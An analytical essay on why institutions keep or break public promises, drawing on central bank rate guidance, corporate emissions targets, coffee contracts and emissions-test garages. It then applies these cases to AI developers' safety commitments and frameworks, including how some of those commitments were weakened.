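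The public seems to have taken the bank's guidance as a commitment to a date. In a later review quoted in The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022), the bank wrote that many people saw it as having broken "its promise". Banking Day's *RBA admits muddied rates messaging during pandemic* describes the public reaction as savage and quotes the bank's admission that its conditions "were not sufficiently clear and were not well understood."

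The bank had a reason to sound certain. Its review concludes that strong guidance, together with other measures, lowered borrowing costs and supported the economy early in the pandemic. The bank was also trying to hold down the yield on government bonds maturing in 2024, and the economist Angela Jackson told The New Daily that this would have been difficult without such guidance. These benefits came as soon as people believed the forecast, whether or not it later came true. But a household that had taken out a large loan because of the forecast could not easily undo that decision in 2022. Like the people who build on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example, it had relied on what it expected the authorities to do, but in this case they did not do it.

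That resembles time inconsistency, but an honest bank with a bad inflation forecast would have issued the same statement, so the RBA's case does not prove that the bank knowingly overstated its confidence. During Britain's inflation, firms misjudged their own prices even though they had much less to gain than the RBA from being believed.

The bank responded to its failure by predicting less. The review says a vaguer or shorter time frame would have been preferable, and the bank has returned to less specific guidance. According to Broker Daily, the board does not intend to publish forecasts of its own interest rate. It will still consider firmer guidance when rates are near their floor, but it plans to use several scenarios to prepare for different outcomes. Less specific guidance is harder to prove wrong, but it also gives borrowers less to plan with.

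The central banks of New Zealand and Norway do publish forecasts of their own rates, and have done so longer than any others. Mirkov and Natvik (2016), in *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts*, tested whether having published a forecast influences the later decision. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified form. Let i* be the rate that the economy now calls for and f the rate that the bank earlier said it would set. If the bank dislikes missing either one, it will choose the rate i that minimizes

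(i − i*)² + λ(i − f)²,

where λ is the weight it gives to sticking to its forecast. The solution is

i = (i* + λf) / (1 + λ).

With λ at zero, the bank ignores what it said before. As λ grows, the rate moves toward the old forecast.

Mirkov and Natvik estimated more elaborate rules and found that past forecasts helped to explain current decisions, even after accounting for the usual influences on interest rates. In the 2013 version of the paper, they describe policymakers as apparently constrained by their most recent forecasts. But an old forecast may instead contain knowledge about the economy that the researchers' equations leave out, in which case it would predict the decision without having influenced it.

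If the constraint is real, publishing a forecast mildly commits a bank to following it, somewhat as asking people to predict their own behavior sometimes changes it. Accuracy alone is then a poor measure of how well a bank understands its own behavior, because the bank can make a forecast come true by sticking to it after the reasons for it no longer hold.

### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

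Corporate climate targets are public pledges with a number and a date, and enough have now expired for researchers to count how many firms met them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets for 2020. Of these, 633 (61 percent) met their targets and 88 (8 percent) failed. The targets of the other 320 (31 percent) had disappeared.

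The data come from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies a yearly questionnaire about their emissions. Jiang and colleagues kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of either a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. They then looked at the last time each firm reported on its target:

- If the firm said then that it had reached the target, the researchers coded the target as achieved, even if this was before 2020.
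- If the firm was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it, they coded it as failed.
- If the firm had stopped mentioning the target before 2021 without having reached it, they coded it as disappeared.

The sample excluded firms that had stopped answering CDP altogether. A firm with several targets counted as failed if it missed any of them, and as disappeared only if it had neither achieved nor missed any. So a firm that achieved one target and dropped another without saying so counted as a success.

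The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the targets that disappeared. Among the firms whose outcome is known, 88 percent succeeded. If every disappearance counts as a failure, the figure is 61 percent. Neither figure is quite fair, because some firms seem to have dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one, while others probably expected to miss theirs.

Jiang and colleagues could check some of the disappeared targets against the emissions the firms later reported. Among firms with targets for total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output or sales, 63 percent would have missed them. If the same share held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 72 percent of the whole sample would have reached their targets. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them.

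Even 72 percent may overstate how often companies in general meet their targets. Firms largely reported their own outcomes, and those with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. The pandemic may also have cut some firms' emissions without any effort on their part.

The success rate may also be high because the targets were easy. On average, they called for a cut of about 24 percent, which could be demanding for a cement maker and almost automatic for a company whose electricity supplier was already closing its coal plants. Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the firm missed it, so their data do not show that firms succeeded by aiming low. But the size of a promised cut is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, which depends, as in the investment example, on how far the target lay from what the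 firm would have done without it. Outsiders rarely know that.

Differences between industries suggest that difficulty did matter. Firms in health care and finance, which emit relatively little, had some of the highest success rates, and those in energy and materials had the lowest. In energy, only two firms officially failed, but about 39 percent had targets that disappeared, so counting only admitted failures would make the industry look unusually reliable.

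The researchers found little evidence that firms were penalized for missing their targets. Share prices showed no significant reaction in the days around the release of the CDP data to investors, the publication of the firms' sustainability reports, or news coverage. The researchers also found no significant changes in press sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. They checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, or were forgiving firms because of the pandemic or because the targets had been ambitious, but none of these explained the result. Only 88 firms missed their targets, so the study could have failed to detect a small effect.

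A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone knew the outcome. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms, and only 26 of those acknowledged the failure. Twelve of the successful firms issued a press release about their result, and none of the others did. The news media covered three of the failures, and the researchers found no coverage of the disappearances. The firms had hardly staked their reputations in Schelling's sense, because so few people could see whether they had succeeded. Australians with a mortgage, by contrast, would almost certainly have noticed that the cash rate had gone up.

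Three failures did reach the news. The articles about two of them, at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, put the missed target in the headline. From the day before the article to ten days after it, FedEx's shares did about 4 percent worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's about 6 percent worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage was the cause. All three companies had admitted their failures themselves, so any penalty fell on companies that had been open about them.

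Announcing a target, by contrast, improved press sentiment and environmental ratings, though share prices did not react significantly. A firm could therefore get most of the benefit when it announced a target and lose little if it missed the target years later. This may have attracted less serious promises over time. Firms that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that some may have noticed the lack of consequences and never intended to follow through.

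Firms whose emissions received more news coverage achieved their targets more often. But firms in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information or that put a price on carbon were less likely to report success, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may let a target disappear rather than miss it openly, or that firms elsewhere may be claiming successes that closer scrutiny would disprove.

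## How does competition change the chance that a promise is kept?

None of these records isolates the effect of competition, but economists have a simple theory of what that effect should be. It starts with why anyone keeps a promise that no court will enforce.

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a company deals with the same customers year after year. It could gain something now by breaking a promise to them, but they would then stop trusting it. Let G be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, P any penalty for doing so, and V the extra profit the company makes each year because people trust it. A company that breaks its promise loses V next year, the year after and so on. Each later year counts for less, by a factor d between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. The lost trust is therefore worth

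dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV/(1 − d),

and the company does at least as well by keeping its promise if

G ≤ P + dV/(1 − d).

The discount factor reflects a company's chance of survival as well as its impatience. *Competition and relational contracts in the Rwanda coffee Chain* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2020) applies a version of this condition to coffee mills, multiplying the weight a mill gives to next season's money by the probability that the mill will still be operating then. A company that expects to go bankrupt has little reason to protect its reputation.

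If a company faces no penalty, d = 0.9 and V = $10 million, the right-hand side is 0.9 × $10 million / 0.1 = $90 million. This is the limit on how much the company could gain by breaking its promise and still choose to keep it, so it will keep the promise if breaking it would gain $30 million.

Rivals then take some of the company's customers, which lowers the value of being trusted to 4 a year, and make its survival less certain, which lowers d to 0.8. The limit is now 0.8 × 4 / 0.2 = 16. If the gain from breaking the promise has also risen to 60, perhaps because being first to market matters more, the company will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 44.

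None of these changes would have broken the promise by itself, but any two of them would:

| What rivalry changes | Limit | Gain from breaking | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 30 | Yes |
| d only | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| V only | 36 | 30 | Yes |
| G only | 90 | 60 | Yes |
| d and V | 16 | 30 | No |
| d and G | 40 | 60 | No |
| V and G | 36 | 60 | No |
| All three | 16 | 60 | No |

A company that has kept its word through one such change may therefore break it after the next, without having become any less honest.

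The condition assumes that everyone learns of a broken promise and that nobody ever forgives it. If customers would trust the company again after three years, it would lose only 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 24. It would then break a promise for a gain of 30 even without rivals. It would also do so if outsiders discovered only a quarter of broken promises, which would lower the limit from 90 to 22.5. The firms whose climate targets disappeared were in roughly this position, since hardly anyone noticed.

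### Forecasting with today's values

A company that understands this can still mispredict what it will do. Before the rivals arrive, it sees a gain of 30 and a limit of 90, and it announces in good faith that it will keep its promise. When the promise falls due, the gain is 60 and the limit is 16. The company's mistake was to use the values of G, V and d from the day it made the promise instead of those from the day it would have to choose. Poon and colleagues found a similar mistake in shoppers, who relied too much on the strength of their intentions at the time of the forecast. The company's problem is not quite time inconsistency, because it would have kept its promise if conditions had stayed the same.

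The mistake is especially easy to make with a conditional commitment. A promise to pause if a model proves dangerous takes effect only when the company has a very capable model, which is probably also when releasing it would earn the most. The company therefore needs to estimate G, V and d for a year when the condition is met, because an ordinary year is a poor guide.

Considering several possible futures helps only if the company evaluates each one separately. Suppose it considers the calm values and the competitive ones equally likely. It would break the promise half the time, even though the promise looks safe on average, with a gain of 45 and a limit of 53.

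Even people who see competition coming can misjudge how they will respond to it. In *From self-prediction to self-defeat* (Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky, 2003), negotiators predicted that they would be more competitive against a very competitive opponent than against a less competitive one. But in two further studies, people who expected a very competitive opponent became less competitive. They lowered the price they were willing to accept, made weaker counteroffers and settled for less. In a fourth study, which measured both forecasts and behavior in a single sample, the two again did not match.

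The shoppers and students in earlier experiments mostly predicted the direction of their behavior correctly but misjudged how far they would go, whereas these negotiators got the direction wrong. They gave way merely because they expected a tough opponent. Breaking a promise because a rival is catching up is different from conceding in a negotiation, but in both cases people who expect to stand firm may give way. The Program on Negotiation's *Great expectations?*, a summary of this research, advises negotiators to find out whether a tough opponent has a good alternative or just an aggressive style. A company that is about to drop a safeguard could similarly check whether its rivals are as close as it fears.

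### Does competition make people less scrupulous?

Competition might change how much people care about doing the right thing, as well as what a company gains or loses by keeping a promise. Economists have argued about this for centuries. Adam Smith thought markets would civilize people, while Karl Marx thought they would make people dishonest. Experiments have also produced conflicting results, partly because researchers test the question in different ways.

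In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online experiment with one competitive condition and one control condition. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity or donations to charity.

On average, competition made moral behavior worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval: 0.027 to 0.144), which is a small effect. If moral behavior follows a bell curve, a person whose behavior was average under competition would rank at about the 47th percentile of people who were not competing.

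The results also depended heavily on the experiment's design. Four designs gave clear evidence that competition made behavior worse, and one gave clear evidence that it made behavior better. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three out of ten such experiments. The half of the designs that other teams rated most highly did not show even suggestive evidence of overall harm.

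The participants were recruited online for a short experiment, and few can have had a reputation built over years to lose. The results are therefore better evidence about scruples than about the value of a reputation. They give little reason to expect competition to make honest managers dishonest, but those managers may still break more promises under competition because they have more to gain by breaking them.

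### When the gain rises

The coffee trade provides a direct test of what happens when the gain from breaking a promise rises. Before the harvest, coffee mills sign contracts to deliver to foreign buyers months later. Some contracts fix the price, while others let it follow the world price until delivery. If the world price jumps, a mill with a fixed-price contract can earn more by selling its coffee to someone else, while a mill whose price follows the market has no such reason to default.

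Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, studied 967 loans that a specialized lender made to 272 mills in 24 countries, secured by the mills' coffee sales contracts. They compared the world price at delivery with the futures price for that date when the mill signed the contract. The default rate on fixed-price contracts averaged 13 percent, and it rose by about 3 percentage points for every 10 percent by which the world price exceeded that futures price. On contracts that followed the world price, unexpected price changes had no reliable effect on defaults.

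A mill might also default because it could not deliver. For instance, higher world prices could lead farmers to charge more for their crop and leave the mill short of money. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when the mills had already paid the farmers. Mills were about 12 percentage points more likely to default on fixed-price deliveries due in the week after a sudden price rise than on those due in the week before. The researchers estimate that 42 to 59 percent of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to.

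The defaults had to be inferred from loans that mills repaid very late or not at all, because the lender's records do not show whether the coffee reached the buyer. Other signs of default, such as a different buyer repaying the loan, gave similar results.

The price rises were unexpected, so many of the mills that defaulted probably meant to deliver when they signed. They resemble the company that promised in good faith when its gain was 30 and its limit was 90.

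The contracts were formal documents, but buyers and loan officers told Blouin and Macchiavello that enforcing them in court was almost impossible. Mills had to worry mainly about losing future business with the buyer and the lender if they defaulted. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that this relationship was worth 44 percent of the contract's value in the median case. At that value, default would become profitable once the world price was roughly 44 percent above the agreed price. Much of the observed rise in defaults did come when prices were 50 to 80 percent higher than expected.

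Mills that defaulted were less likely to get another loan from the same lender, especially if the default followed a price rise. But nearly all of them were still operating years later.

Contracts that follow the world price keep the gain from default close to zero, but the mill gives up its protection against a fall in prices. A safety promise could also adjust to the market, for example by becoming less strict when rivals advance. That promise would be easier for the company to keep, but it would protect the public least when competition was most intense.

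### When rivals move in

A rise in the world coffee price makes default more tempting without adding competitors. Macchiavello and Morjaria studied the arrival of competitors in Rwanda, which had 214 operating coffee mills in 2012. Mills often give farmers loans and supplies before the harvest and expect to buy the crop in return. Farmers in turn let the mill delay part of the payment until after the harvest, which helps the farmers save. Nobody can enforce these arrangements in court, so a farmer can take the loan and sell to another mill, and a mill can keep the delayed payment. In a 2019 survey, a third of the farmers who reported delayed payments said a mill had failed to pay them at some point.

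Comparing mills that have many rivals with mills that have few could be misleading, because owners may choose to open new mills near badly run ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore used an engineering model that uses features such as springs and roads to predict where a mill could sensibly operate. They compared mills whose immediate surroundings were equally suitable but that had different amounts of suitable land five to ten kilometers away, where a rival could build. On average, each additional mill within ten kilometers lowered an index of these informal arrangements by 0.28 standard deviations.

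Rival mills seem to have reduced informal arrangements between farmers and mills in two ways. Farmers who lived closer to competing mills had fewer such arrangements with their own mill, as one would expect if a nearby alternative makes cheating more tempting. The arrangements were also less common when a mill faced more rivals that a given farmer could not sell to. Since these rivals do not affect that farmer's temptation to cheat, they probably reduced the arrangements by making the mill less profitable and less likely to survive, which lowers V and d.

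An additional mill reduced farmers' revenue by about 8 percent. Farmers sold less coffee to mills overall and processed more of it at home, where a kilogram of coffee cherries earned them about 140 Rwandan francs instead of 200.

The index measures how much mills and farmers used these arrangements, not how often they broke them. Competition may mainly have stopped people from making promises that the other side would no longer have believed, an effect that a count of broken promises would miss.

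The average mill in the study already had six competitors, and an additional one seemed to have less effect on mills with fewer than four, so the result is weaker evidence about industries with few firms. Rwandan farmers also had unusually few alternatives to informal promises because they lacked good access to banks and courts.

### When customers want the promise broken

Competition also gives a company more reason to please its customers, who may not be the people its promise protects. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. A garage is supposed to test honestly for the public's benefit, but the driver who chooses the garage wants to pass. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot attract drivers by charging less.

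*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a facility passed roughly one more out of every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times that effect. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same facility the next year.

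Three comparisons make it unlikely that areas with many garages just had cleaner cars. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not pass more cars when other facilities were nearby. Competition had little effect on pass rates for cars from 2001 onward, which were harder to pass fraudulently. It also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

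New garages responded to each nearby competitor about four times as strongly as established ones did. They had few regular customers, and 40 percent of them closed within a year, so they had less future business to protect. But new garages without a nearby competitor were stricter than established ones. A low chance of survival apparently made a garage lenient only if it could also win customers from a competitor.

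Carmakers facing fiercer competition also cheated more on emissions, according to a study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The study used emissions measurements more reliable than laboratory tests, which some Volkswagen cars could detect. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available.

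### When competition rewards reliability

Competition can also give a company more reason to keep its word. V is the difference between what a company earns when people trust it and what it earns when they don't. A monopolist may earn almost as much without trust, because its customers have nowhere else to go. If it makes 12 a year when they trust it and 10 when they don't, V is 2, and with d = 0.9 the limit is 18. A company with many rivals might make 5 a year when trusted and nothing otherwise, so its V is 5. Even if rivalry reduces d to 0.8, its limit is 20, which means it has more to lose by breaking a promise than the monopolist does.

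Some evidence fits this argument. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competition kept more goods in stock, and another that links competition to timely delivery. Customers rely on both, even when the company hasn't explicitly promised them. But other studies found that factories and some retailers held less stock when they faced more competition.

Competition can also encourage companies to trust their customers. Macchiavello and Morjaria describe evidence from the sudden entry of a new ice manufacturer in Sierra Leone, which is consistent with firms offering more credit when competition increases. They note that studies of such credit usually consider cases in which only the customer can cheat, by not paying. In Rwanda, where the mill could cheat too, competition weakened the arrangements.

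Theory also gives reasons to doubt that competition always leads to misconduct. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specializing in a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. A niche may protect a firm's profits, which would leave it with more to lose. An emotional response would work more like a personal penalty for the decision-maker.

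Much seems to depend on whether the people a promise protects can take their business elsewhere. A shopper who finds empty shelves can go to another supermarket, but someone who breathes exhaust fumes has no say in where the driver gets the car tested. An AI developer's promise to pause is more like the emissions test, because it protects the public at large, while many paying customers would probably rather have the new model. Developers that blame competition for loosening their promises are therefore at least describing a real pressure. Competition would instead encourage companies to keep their promises if customers or employees left those that broke them. Engineers may be best placed to do this, because an engineer who joined a company for its safety promise can leave more easily when several rivals are hiring.

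## What have AI developers promised, and what did they do?

AI developers have made enough public promises since 2023 for researchers to check them in bulk. The first large set came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing powerful models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

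### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For example, one commitment concerned model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so a company could earn one point each for its cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can reach the weights. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

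OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent and Google 77 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13 percent. The average was 52 or 53 percent, depending on the version of the paper. For the security of model weights it was only 17 percent, and eleven companies got no points at all. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but eleven zeros and a top score of two points out of three cannot produce an average that high.)

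These scores measure disclosure. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, so a zero can mean that it did nothing or that it did the work but didn't disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company may have good reasons not to reveal how it protects its model weights.

High scores can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also acted against the commitment. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research, although earlier in 2024 it had disbanded the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

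Many of the points also take almost no effort to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which a company selling them would want to do anyway. Fourteen got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, but eight of those don't make audio or image models. A company has little to gain by breaking promises like these, so keeping them is weak evidence of how it would act under competitive pressure.

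A yes-or-no indicator could miss signs of strain. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of a new model, GPT-4o, in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI had promised to test its models and did test this one, so it still received the point for testing.

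Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, but the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The promise was vague enough that these programs arguably complied.

### What the safety frameworks promise

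It is easier to check whether companies published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul in May 2024, which were due by the next large AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty as having published a framework. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies as having failed to keep the promise, apparently including IBM and Samsung.

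The companies without frameworks did not publish them later. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, still recommended that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) each publish one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much companies promise in the twelve published frameworks by scoring each against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 percent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. They also reflect wording, because "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

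A company can raise a score of this kind by promising more, whether or not it keeps the promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. (Their employer, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

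### How the promises change

A company can also rewrite a promise before it comes due. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and compared successive versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Of just over 300 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (about 75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a strengthening, the share falls to slightly under half of all changes.

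Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, would learn that a given commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64 percent of the changes, they would not. That figure includes many cases in which the account mentioned the general topic but did not say what had happened to the commitment. Without them, the share falls to 30 percent. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings.

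Google DeepMind set a limit for models that speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of what would count. The next version of the limit refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". The company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the new limit is vaguer and will be easier to stay within later.

Language models from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' codes differed fairly often on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Their codes matched much more closely on whether a commitment had become weaker.

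A developer can weaken a promise without changing its conduct, as OpenAI seems to have done with outside testing. Its first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and its list of changes did not mention this. Yet the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment in 2026, partly because the company works with a range of outside testers.

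The institute's index covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside reviewers grade the companies on 37 indicators. In 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, so the grades are best read as the opinion of informed critics. But it is on record that the four companies loosened their pledges, whatever the reviewers' outlook.

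### Promises with a known outcome

The table below includes a promise or policy, whether kept or broken, only if the company stated it publicly, an outsider could tell roughly what would count as keeping it, and someone has since reported what happened. The table draws on the audits; *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report in *Fortune*; and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a post by a blogger who follows the industry closely. It leaves out the pledges to pause.

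| Who and when | Promise or policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for controlling superintelligent AI | The team in charge got far less, according to Kahn's sources, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year |
| Eight makers of audio or image models, 2023–24 | "Robust provenance or watermarking" for what the models produce | By the end of 2024, six companies (Google among them) met all of Wang and colleagues' indicators, Stability AI met some and Apple none |
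| 16 companies, 2023–24 | To share safety information with governments | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute examine their models; the other 14 published no comparable evidence |
| 20 companies, from May 2024 | To publish a safety framework | 12 did, two published something narrower, and six published nothing |
| xAI, 2025 | To share the results of its safety evaluations | It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them |
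| Anthropic, September 2023 | To adopt stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, when its models called for them | It adopted them, by its own account |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, before 2024 | Bans on military uses | All four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 |
| Anthropic, by early 2026 | Limits on how the military may use its models | It refused to drop them in a dispute with the US Department of War |

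The test excludes some promises that people relied on. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In Mowshowitz's judgment, Anthropic's models clearly were the frontier by 2026, and people who complained were told that the company had never made such a promise. Oliver Habryka, a critic who considers Anthropic's written commitments unambiguous, concedes the evidence in this case is mostly private.

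### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's promise of computing power is the best-documented failure in the table, though even its outcome is debatable. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and invited researchers to apply for jobs on it. The promise could therefore help OpenAI recruit immediately, while the company would have to provide the computing power over the next four years.

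Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its computing budget never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI reset computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more between resets. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second schedule, a small budget in the first year would not have broken the promise. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem as a whole, and had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". When the four years end in July 2027, 20 percent of the computing power that OpenAI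 had in mid-2023 may be a small part of what it uses, and it could conceivably claim to have kept its promise.

That reading is generous. If OpenAI had meant to give up a fifth of a scarce resource, it would presumably have worked out how to count it, and would not have turned down requests from a team so far below its share. The missing definition is some evidence that OpenAI never planned how to keep the promise.

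Conditions also appear to have changed. Sutskever sat on the board that tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he lost his influence when Altman returned. The team had no one else with enough standing to argue for its share of computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access got worse after that, while a sixth said the trouble had been there from the start.

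OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took as a shift away from theoretical work on future systems. The shift may reflect a sincere change of mind about which research is useful, but it doesn't explain why the team was short of resources while OpenAI still described its work as vital.

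### xAI's thresholds and the bans on military work

xAI published a draft framework on February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and a final version in August. The draft named specific levels of capability that would count as dangerous. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's level for cyberattacks, as Stelling and colleagues note, and the August version no longer contained the levels. Had xAI kept them, it would have been selling a model that was over its own limit.

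The levels appeared only in a draft, so xAI can say that it broke no rule in force. The company hasn't published an account of its revisions, and Zhu, who traced four version changes, found no explanation for any of them. The August version also weakened a commitment to let outsiders test the company's safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify".

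AI developers dropped their bans on military uses more slowly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once had such bans and then joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defense partnerships. The change in incentives is fairly clear, since a company that stays out of defense work leaves the contracts to rivals that don't. These reversals may not have been broken promises, because a rule against military use covers what customers may do now, and a company can publish one without promising to keep it in place. But people who joined a company because of its ban may well have understood it as a promise.

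Mistral has offered something like a defense of its missing framework. After failing the index, it told Axios that it releases its model weights openly, so its customers can decide how to deploy the models and add the controls they need. This is an argument against having a few developers decide what is safe for everyone. Mistral could have made it before signing in Seoul, because its business already relied on open models.

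### Is a stand taken now worth more than a promise?

Anthropic went against this trend in early 2026, when it refused to drop limits on military use of its models, as the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted. The company still had limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons in June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, although the institute's reviewers criticized other parts of its military work.

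In one post, Mowshowitz both credits Anthropic for the refusal and faults it for abandoning its commitment to pause. He sees "a lot more hope" in a company that takes a particular stand now than in one that says it will take that stand later.

The experiments on self-prediction give him some support, because a company that refuses something today doesn't have to forecast its own behavior. An outsider also learns more from a refusal than from a promise, because a company can make a promise it doesn't intend to keep.

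OpenAI is one of the four companies that had weakened their pledges to pause by mid-2026. Yet in August 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, named after a popular site for sharing AI models. So the company paused when it had a concrete reason to, even after loosening its promise. But two weeks is short, and a company that has just seen a security failure may have selfish reasons to stop and fix it.

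Comparing stands with promises in this way is not quite fair, because people hear about a stand only when a company takes one, while a promise is on the record before anyone knows whether the company will keep it. A fair test would also count the many times a company could have taken a stand but gave in. Each time OpenAI's leaders turned down a request from the safety team, they knew what they would have to give up to honor the promise, and they chose not to honor it. The same is true of each step four companies took to open their models to military use.

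The dispute with the Department of War also fits both descriptions. By defending limits it had already set, Anthropic was keeping to an earlier statement and taking a new stand. Having the limits in writing may have made it easier to refuse, since everyone would have seen it give way. If so, promises help produce the stands that Mowshowitz finds more convincing.

AI developers kept some of their promises. Twelve companies published the frameworks they had promised, and Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, which probably cost much more than publishing a framework. Mowshowitz remarks, however, that Anthropic changed some of its requirements when they became inconvenient.

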